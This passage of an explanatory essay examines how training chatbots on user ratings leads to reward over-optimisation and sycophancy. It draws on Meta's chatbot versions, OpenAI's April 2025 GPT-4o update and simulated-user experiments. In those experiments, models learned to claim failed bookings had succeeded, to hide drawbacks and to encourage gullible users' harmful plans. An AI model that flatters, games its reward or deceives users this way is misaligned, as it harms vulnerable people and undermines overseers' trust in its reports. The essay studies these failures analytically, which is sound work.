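A decline more likely comes from changes in the classifier's errors. Suppose that in the labelled data, replies with one exclamation mark got more hearts than replies with none, and no reply had ten. The classifier has to extrapolate to ten, and may well score those replies higher still. Nobody will notice as long as the chat model never writes ten exclamation marks. But training makes high-scoring replies more likely, so it moves the chat model towards these replies. Gao and colleagues describe the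 same problem with length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

The usual test of a classifier won't show whether a higher score means better replies, because the held-out replies come from the same chat model as the training replies. Nie and colleagues published a more useful test, using data from Meta's social chatbots. They trained a reward model on annotators' comparisons up to September 2024, then tested it on later batches collected as the chatbot and its traffic changed.

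| Batch of comparisons | Reward model of September 2024 | Reward model retrained with that batch |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | – |
| October | 57.2% | 72.1% |
| November | 55.8% | 72.5% |
| December | 57.5% | 74.2% |

The figures are for comparisons of replies in finished conversations, where guessing would score 50%. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves, the September reward model's score fell from 60.8% on its own batch to between 50.0% and 51.3% on the later ones, so within a month it was little better than guessing. New features and new kinds of conversation probably account for some of the drop, and we can't separate their effect from that of changes in the chat model. Either way, the reward model had become a poor measure of the replies the next version was being trained to write.

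### The over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how quality rises and falls as selection gets stronger. To avoid paying people for so many judgments, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labelled pairs of replies with this "gold" model and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labels. Then they optimised the chat model against a proxy and scored its replies with the gold model.

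With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ as the distance from the original chat model, two formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors offset that gain. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-$N$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with height $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning, it is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with height $\beta d$.

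With invented best-of-$N$ coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 candidates to reach.

| Candidates | KL divergence (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

A live chatbot with four candidates would be far from the peak here. With a worse classifier, at $\beta = 0.63$, the peak would come at four candidates and reach only 0.40. For reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is at 7.4 nats, with a reward of 1.36. Training passes such a point without any effort by the developer, whereas drawing 60,000 candidates requires a deliberate choice.

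Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$N$ formula using data up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it up to 60,000, which is better evidence than choosing a formula to fit all the data afterwards. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger chat model gained less from the training but peaked at almost the same distance.

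The curves are averages, and results for single questions are much more erratic. When the chat model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer the proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge.

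### What later work adds

The chat models in these experiments belonged to the GPT-3 family and are now outdated, but the rise and fall in quality has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train without a separate reward model, so removing the classifier doesn't remove over-optimisation.

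Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward from best-of-$N$ has at most one turning point as $N$ grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on how good the replies are at each level of the score.

The kettle example can illustrate the rise and fall. Rank all the chat model's possible replies by score, and suppose the chance that a reply is good climbs evenly with its rank, from 0% at the bottom to 95% at the 95th percentile. The top 5% are all false promises of a refund, which the classifier mistakes for excellent answers. The share of good replies sent is then

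$$\frac{N}{N+1}\,(0.95)^{N+1},$$

which is 45% for one reply, 62% for the best of four, 56% for the best of eight and 39% for the best of 16. The average score rises at every step. For ordinary pairs of replies this classifier is quite accurate, so its overall accuracy would give little warning.

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

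$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of reward among replies, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. With little data, extra divergence brings no further gain and only exposes the chat model to the proxy's errors, so the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the data.

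They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, with $R^2$ between about 0.95 and 0.99. Plain $\log M$ fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the slow growth is more certain than the square root. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The experiment used comparisons but no human labels, and it reweighted existing replies instead of training a chat model, so a developer with binary labels can use the general finding of slow growth but not the specific numbers.

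### Fifteen versions of Meta's social chatbot

Nie and colleagues give the best public example of over-optimisation in a live product. They finished 15 versions of their chat model between March 2024 and March 2025, starting from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024. For each version, the team sampled recent conversations, had annotators compare and rewrite replies, retrained the reward models, and fine-tuned the chat model, starting with imitation of selected replies and ending with reinforcement learning. Each of the eight later versions went through a seven-day A/B test.

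Before the launch, annotators' preference for the chatbot over GPT-4o rose from 38.5% for version 2 to 46.2% for version 7. The rate at which replies broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% for version 2 to 5.8% for version 8. But version 7 scored lower than the Llama baseline on a mathematics benchmark (50.5% compared with 68.0%) and a programming benchmark (66.6% compared with 86.0%).

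The team tried five classifiers and kept two, one predicting whether a user will continue the conversation and the other whether they will give a thumbs-up. It dropped the three for love reactions, thumbs-downs and written feedback. In a small study, the two it kept agreed well with the reward model trained on annotators' preferences, and their scores rose from version 7 to version 12.

But the team decided against using them as rewards in reinforcement learning, and gave four reasons:

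- Users often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so the classifier favoured wordy answers over questions.
- Thumbs-up clustered at the end of conversations, among thanks and good-night wishes, much like the hearts that taught Meta AI to say "bye".
- The share of positive labels differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier could do well by recognising the use.
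- The classifiers relied too much on the mood of earlier turns and too little on the last reply.

The last two biases should partly cancel when training compares replies to the same prompt. The first two concern the reply itself, and reinforcement learning would reward them directly. Nie and colleagues report no measurements of any of the four biases and no A/B test of a version trained on these signals, so the decision seems to rest on observation and caution.

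The two classifiers were used to rank candidate replies for the imitation data instead of as a reward for reinforcement learning. Ranking is safer because one round of it can shift the chat model only so far, a limit that reinforcement learning lacks.

### The failure of version 12

The clearest failure involved the main reward model, which the team had trained on annotators' preferences rather than users' clicks. Before each release, they measured how often this model scored the new version's reply higher than the old one's, separately for internal traffic (from staff and hired testers) and user traffic. The A/B tests measured breadth, the average share of periods in which a person used the product, and depth, the amount of use among people who used it at all.

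| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, internal traffic | Win rate, user traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 57.3% | 68.1% |
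| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic but the worst result with users. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had led the chat model to produce replies that the reward model could not score reliably. That is plausible, although the fall in depth is only just larger than its 2.7-point margin of error. They also mention excessive emojis, but they report emojis in 16.7% of version 12's replies, hardly more than version 11's 15.9% and less than version 10's 20.2%.

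Afterwards the team decided that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. They report that versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% and still had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11, at 66.5%, had also done very well. The gap between the two kinds of traffic looks like a better warning, since it was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version. Any threshold is still a guess, because there was only one failure to learn from.

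The other versions mostly succeeded. Seven of the eight raised breadth and seven raised depth, but only six raised both, and for four of those both gains were statistically clear. Some of the gains came from new features, since image generation alone raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9. More use isn't the same as better replies, so even the successful versions provide little evidence about satisfaction.

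The V12 episode is indirect evidence about user labels. The reward model that failed had cleaner data than any classifier trained on clicks would, so such a classifier would probably be at least as easy to exploit. In a separate experiment, a reward model of this kind still agreed with a single annotator only about 60% of the time, and about 71% of the time when three annotators were unanimous.

### KL penalties and early stopping

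The KL penalty is the most common precaution, but the evidence that it helps more than stopping training early is weak. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that it raised the proxy reward at a given distance from the starting model, but not the gold reward, which depended only on that distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Early stopping takes less work and would work perfectly if the developer knew where quality peaks. The developer can't tell from the score, because it is still rising at that point. Khalaf and colleagues have an algorithm that finds the best number of candidates, but it needs a set of replies with both proxy scores and true rewards. In practice, the developer has to ask people to judge replies at several strengths of selection. In the invented kettle case, a few hundred judgments of the highest-scoring replies would expose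 the false promises. How much work this takes depends on how easily the judges can spot the errors.

### A second reward model, and ensembles

A second reward model can serve as a check if it doesn't share the first one's errors. For version 12, the team's second model, which compared two replies side by side, rated the new version better 66.8% of the time on user traffic, so it didn't detect the problem there. The win rate on internal traffic did reveal it. The classifiers for continuing and for a thumbs-up also seem not to have detected it, since Nie and colleagues describe those classifiers' scores as rising up to version 12. In this case, checking different conversations was more useful than applying a different model to the same ones.

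An ensemble averages several models. In the normal example, averaging four classifiers with independent errors would cut the error variance to a quarter and raise the gain in quality from 0.73 to 0.92, out of a possible 1.03. If half the error variance were common to all four, the gain would be only 0.81. Classifiers trained on the same clicks would all learn that farewells get hearts, and averaging can't remove an error they all share. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, note that averaging had brought limited improvements in earlier work. They therefore also tried using the lowest of the models' rewards, so that a reply scores well only if every model gives it a high reward.

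### Retraining on fresh replies

Retraining the classifier on the new chat model's replies has the best evidence of these remedies, because it deals with unfamiliar replies directly. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if the developer splits the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, retraining before each:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

The extra gain is $\beta d \log k$. At the earlier peak, four rounds would add 1.88 to a reward of 1.36. This assumes the coefficients stay the same from round to round, which is probably too optimistic.

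Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of training with a simulated annotator. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, but for most methods the gains levelled off after three, and no method eliminated it. Pooling the data from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting from the original chat model each time was the safest choice, since a model that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early damage. Their chat model had only 410 million parameters, so the details may not apply to larger models.

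Meta's results support the same conclusion at a much larger scale. Besides the recovery in the reward model's accuracy, an A/B test found that training on prompts from the latest version's traffic gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than training on prompts from older versions. But if users keep giving hearts to farewells, each new classifier will learn to favour them again.

### Style filters and helpfulness as a constraint

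Filters for length, emojis or stock phrases each target only one feature, and they don't always reduce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a correction for length did not relieve over-optimisation and might have made it worse. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the chat model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Cleaning the training data and prompts worked better, and cut repetitive phrases in live traffic by 60%.

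A constraint on helpfulness or accuracy is more general. As in CRRAFT, the developer discards any candidate that fails a separate check, then ranks the rest. In the kettle case, suppose a check catches nine in ten of the false promises and lets everything else through. The best number of passing candidates to rank is then about 13, up from 4 without the check, and the share of good replies at the peak rises from 62% to 82%. With more candidates than that, the false promises that passed the check are chosen more and more often, so the check delays the decline but doesn't prevent it.

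That calculation depends on the check and the classifier making different mistakes. Han and colleagues suggested such a constraint for hearts but tested helpfulness only as a weighted reward.

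## When users' approval is the wrong target

Retraining, ensembles and early stopping all deal with errors in the classifier. But even with a classifier that predicts users' approval perfectly, training can make the replies worse, because people sometimes approve of replies that aren't good for them.

For a single prompt, the direction of the change depends on a covariance. Let $q(y)$ be the chance that reply $y$ serves the user, and take the reward $\log r$ with $\beta = 1$, for which the best model is the original model conditioned on a good label. The average of $q$ under that model is

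$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[q\,r]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r]} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[q] + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(q,r)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r]}.$$

Training therefore helps users if the replies that serve them tend to earn more good labels than other replies, and harms them if those replies tend to earn fewer. In the kettle example, the covariance is −0.048 and the average score is 0.32, so the share of replies that serve the man falls by 15 percentage points, from 90% to 75%.

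The covariance is probably positive on most prompts, since people generally prefer a recipe that works to one that doesn't. But it can be negative for whole kinds of conversation, and an average over all conversations would hide this.

### Why people approve of bad answers

The man with the kettle rates the reply at home, before he has driven to the shop and seen whether it helped. Williams, Carroll and colleagues call this problem myopia in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They add that users can't see everything a chatbot does. If it tries to book a flight, fails, and reports success, the user has good reason to press thumbs-up.

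People also like agreement. Someone who describes a quarrel with a sister usually hopes to hear that the sister was wrong. A user who is falsely promised a refund finds out when the shop refuses to pay it, but no similar event will show that the advice about the sister was bad.

The chatbot can also change what the user approves of. If it persuades someone that a reckless plan is sensible, their rating will reflect that new opinion. A classifier trained on such ratings can't distinguish replies that met users' wishes from replies that changed those wishes.

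### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's rules for its models already forbade such sycophancy. Fortune quotes the rule that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

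In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One change was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

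A modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and users' ratings score the flattering one 0.5 higher. With weights of 0.7 on the primary reward and 0.3 on the ratings, the honest reply leads by 0.06. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the flattering reply leads by 0.06. At $\beta = 0.1$, training would roughly halve the odds of the flattering reply over the honest one in the first case, and nearly double them in the second.

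OpenAI's offline evaluations before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Late on 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

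*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in its post that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but they give rather different impressions of how much the company knew.

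### What OpenAI did not publish

Neither post describes the primary reward signal or gives the weight on the new reward or the size of the gains in the A/B test. OpenAI also didn't publish an ablation comparing the update with the same update trained without the thumbs reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to putting too much weight on conversations that users liked. That supports OpenAI's explanation, but outsiders still can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings rather than the other changes.

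The new reward may not have been the whole cause. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March one. Users' preferences may have shaped that version too, since OpenAI said in its first post that it regularly uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models.

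Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on a different signal, the head-to-head choices that ChatGPT asked users to make millions of times a day. They also report that early versions trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. So users' approval could rise a good deal without much change in what the model could do.

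### Should ratings reward a model or only assess it?

Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) reports tech writer Zvi Mowshowitz's accusation that OpenAI is "optimizing for engagement". Some critics want developers to use binary ratings only to assess finished models, not as a reward in training. OpenAI says the ratings are often useful and has not promised in its posts to stop training on them.

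The critics' rule of using ratings only for assessment would reduce the pressure towards flattery, because a reward acts on every reply over thousands of training steps, whereas an A/B test only chooses among a handful of finished versions. But the rule wouldn't have prevented the April release, because the A/B test was also favourable. It used thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which can favour a flattering model. The rule is safe only if other evidence can override the ratings.

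OpenAI said that problems with deception, hallucination or personality could now block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good, and that it would add evaluations of sycophancy. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions before release.

OpenAI's later conduct was mixed. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, and experts agreed it was safer. Some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. In December, Low (2025) reposted a report that Altman thought OpenAI had mitigated the worst effects of training on user feedback and could now benefit from the rest. One person who had worked on the model said the feedback had produced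 a "wow" bump in daily users.

Meta kept its classifiers of user behaviour out of reinforcement learning more because of bias in the labels than because of harm to users. Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI's failed update.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues ran the controlled experiment that OpenAI's posts lack, though with simulated users. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by another language model, which also rated the conversations. The researchers then used KTO to train the first model on the best- and worst-rated conversations. They used 128,000 different opening situations across four settings.

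| Setting | What users rewarded | What the chat model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking travel | No mention of a failed booking | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

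The original model had behaved almost entirely well, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The advice setting comes closest to showing a model change what people approve of, because the chatbot influenced what the user did and then received a rating that reflected how the user felt about it.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some users gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else proper advice.

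The sensible majority gives gullible users little protection because the formula for the best model sets the probabilities separately for each context $x$. If the context reveals what kind of person is writing, other people's ratings don't affect the result. Suppose about 2% of users are gullible, and 90% of them would approve of a harmful reply, compared with 5% of other users. A responsible reply would get approval from 40% of gullible users and 70% of the others. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, the expected approval is about 7% for the harmful reply and 69% for the responsible one. If it can recognise a gullible user, the figures for that user are 90% and 40%, so the harmful reply scores higher. With a smaller share of gullible users, training has fewer examples to learn from, but the formula still favours the same reply to them.

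Annotators are safer in this respect because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Annotators can still be fooled, though, and Williams and colleagues cite concurrent work by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human annotators on factual and coding questions.

### Safeguards that missed the problem

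Williams and colleagues mixed public safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations that looked harmful. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from travelling instead, which is harder to notice.

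Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem in many cases, with training on users' approval often leaving scores unchanged even when every simulated user could be manipulated. When only 2% could be, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not make the therapy conversations safer, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have thought the problem was shrinking.

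An A/B test would have similar trouble detecting harm to a small group. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test with 10,000 users, that is about seven people, and any harm to them would barely change the average.

The experiment shows what such a reward can teach a model, but not how often this would happen in a real product. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users easy to manipulate, and they admit that the advice setting is unrealistic. In the therapy setting, the user's description hinted at gullibility, though they report the same result when the model wasn't told this. The effect also appeared in larger models, including the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They didn't test real users because of the cost and ethical problems.

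### How people rate agreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with human participants. The researchers first took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in all of these posts, but eleven current chat models took the writer's side in an average of 51% of them.

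Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then tested how such agreement affects people. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much the supportive replies changed the average answer on seven-point scales.

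| Outcome | Imagined conflict, varied tone | Imagined conflict, varied source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants gave higher ratings to the replies that left them less willing to make amends. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the supportive one. Neither a friendlier tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply changed these effects on judgment.

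The preference was modest. In the live chats, the quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, judging by the published interval. If the ratings were roughly normal, a random person from the supportive group would give a higher rating than a random person from the critical group about 59% of the time. But training can turn a small preference into a large change. If a supportive reply got a thumbs-up 60% of the time and a critical one 50%, training on $\log r$ with $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the ratio of supportive to critical replies by about six.

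The live experiment is better evidence that chatbots influence users than that they harm them. According to their 2025 preprint of the same title, Cheng and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, whatever had happened. No outside judge had decided who was in the wrong, so the critical chatbot may have made some participants feel guilty when they had behaved well. The imagined conflicts don't have this problem, because forum readers had already blamed the person whose place participants took.

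The study also had no neutral condition, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from liking support and how much from disliking criticism. A classifier trained on these ratings would learn to prefer the supportive reply either way. But a developer who wants replies that people will accept and that still help them needs to know whether gentler disagreement would have earned better ratings.

All eleven models in the first part affirmed users more often than people did, although their developers used different data and methods. So while user ratings can amplify sycophancy, removing them from the reward wouldn't eliminate it.

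### Whose judgment counts

The argument for following users' approval is that users know what they want, while annotators have to guess and company rules impose one group's taste on everyone else. OpenAI conceded in its first post that a single default personality can't suit 500 million people a week, and it promised more choice of personalities and some form of democratic feedback.

Another argument is based on autonomy. When OpenAI employees debated companion chatbots in 2020, some of them held that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. The users who fought to keep GPT-4o made a similar claim. Fortune (2026) reported their protests before the model's retirement on 13 February, and put their number at perhaps 100,000, or 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily users. They disliked the newer model's colder personality and its added guardrails, some of which discouraged the relationships they had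 formed with GPT-4o. They had used GPT-4o for months, knew the criticisms and still wanted it, so their approval was more considered than a rating given on impulse.

These users are a hard case because a chatbot can create a lasting preference. Months of validation may have served them well or may have made them less able to do without it, and their loyalty doesn't show which. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. The cases don't show how often the chatbot caused the crisis, but they make it hard to treat approval as proof of benefit.

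Users' ratings also leave out other people whom the advice affects, which is a problem even when users judge their own interests perfectly. In the conflicts Cheng and colleagues studied, the person who never received an apology could not rate the chatbot's advice.

Deferring to users seems most reasonable when they can see the result and bear the consequences, as with the length or tone of an answer. It is much less reasonable for facts they can't check yet and for disputes with people who aren't in the conversation. Written rules can cover those cases, but somebody has to choose the rules and notice when a model breaks them. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released a model update that flattered users even though it had a rule against flattery.

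### Judging people by what they do

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan examine a general form of this dispute in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, while the guest wishes somebody would take the bowl away. The researchers model a person as two selves, an impulsive one that reacts to the next item and a considered one that thinks ahead, and they treat the considered self's wishes as the person's real preferences.

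The model concerns feeds of posts or videos. Each item is worth $v$ on average to the considered self, and the time it takes would be worth $W$ elsewhere. After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability $k$. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self keeps going with probability $p$ per item. If the person visits at all, the expected session length $T$ and the expected benefit $S$ are

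$$T = \frac{1}{1-k} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-k} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The first terms cover the part of the session that the considered self wants, and the second terms cover the part after that self has had enough. The considered self decides whether to visit and stays away if $S$ would be negative. The table uses invented values, with $v = 2$ and $W = 1$.

| Considered interest $k$ | Impulsive pull $p$ | Session length $T$ | Benefit $S$ |
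|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same session length, but one user gains nothing and the other gains a lot. A company that sees only session length can't tell these users apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only the impulsive pull, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit. If the pull is any stronger, the user quits abruptly. This can happen even if the company only wants to make its users happy.

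The model is a simplification, and a chatbot that answers questions differs from a feed. But a classifier that predicts whether the user will continue the conversation has the same weakness.

### Would retention be a better target?

After the April update, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but didn't say how it would measure it. Retention is an obvious candidate because the company already records it. In the model of the two selves, retention has an advantage over session length because the considered self decides whether to come back, so returning shows that the person expects some benefit. If people differ in what else they could do with their time, a more useful product will keep more of them. Chai's tests fit this distinction in one respect, since the label that increased conversation length the most improved retention the least.

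This reasoning assumes that users can accurately judge how much they benefit, and sycophancy undermines that assumption. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that people described the supportive chatbot as fair or objective about as often as the critical one. A user who mistakes flattery for honest advice can decide to come back even after long thought, so using retention as the measure may correct for impulse but not for this mistake.

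In OpenAI's A/B test, users were more likely to return daily to the sycophantic version, and in all three of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, supportive replies made people more inclined to return. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an OpenAI and MIT study that surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that use caused the harm, since lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more, but it does mean that heavy use is a poor sign of well-being. For the same reason, the link that Han and colleagues found between hearts and retention doesn't show that hearts measure benefit.

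None of these results covers a year or more. Many users complained within days of the April update reaching everyone, and a sycophantic model may eventually lose users. But a company that waited to find out would be training its current model on reactions to one it had already replaced.

### Would later ratings help?

Delayed ratings address the kettle problem directly. Suppose the chatbot asks the man a week later whether the answer helped, and men in his position approve of the true answers 70% of the time and the false promise 5% of the time. Training on $\log r$ with $\beta = 1$ would then cut the false promise from 10% of replies to under 1%, whereas the same training on immediate ratings raised it to 25%.

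Because of the delay, fewer people will answer, and those who do may not remember which of several replies they followed. Someone who felt badly let down may have stopped using the chatbot and never see the question. A developer could still learn something from a small sample, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest combining limited extra data of this kind with a model of how people behave, instead of assuming that behaviour shows what people want.

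The wording of the question also matters. If the developer asks "Did the shop give you a refund?", the man can report the fact even if he liked the chatbot, but asking "Was this helpful?" just measures his approval again later. For bookings, repairs and computer code, a developer can often ask about the result or check it directly.

Advice about a quarrel rarely has such a result. A user convinced by the chatbot may not apologise, may lose touch with the sister, and may conclude a month later that the chatbot was right about her. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, so the user might never learn what the advice left out. They measured opinions straight after the conversation, so their results don't show whether those opinions would have changed with time. A user asked to rate the advice later could make the same mistake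 here with more confidence.
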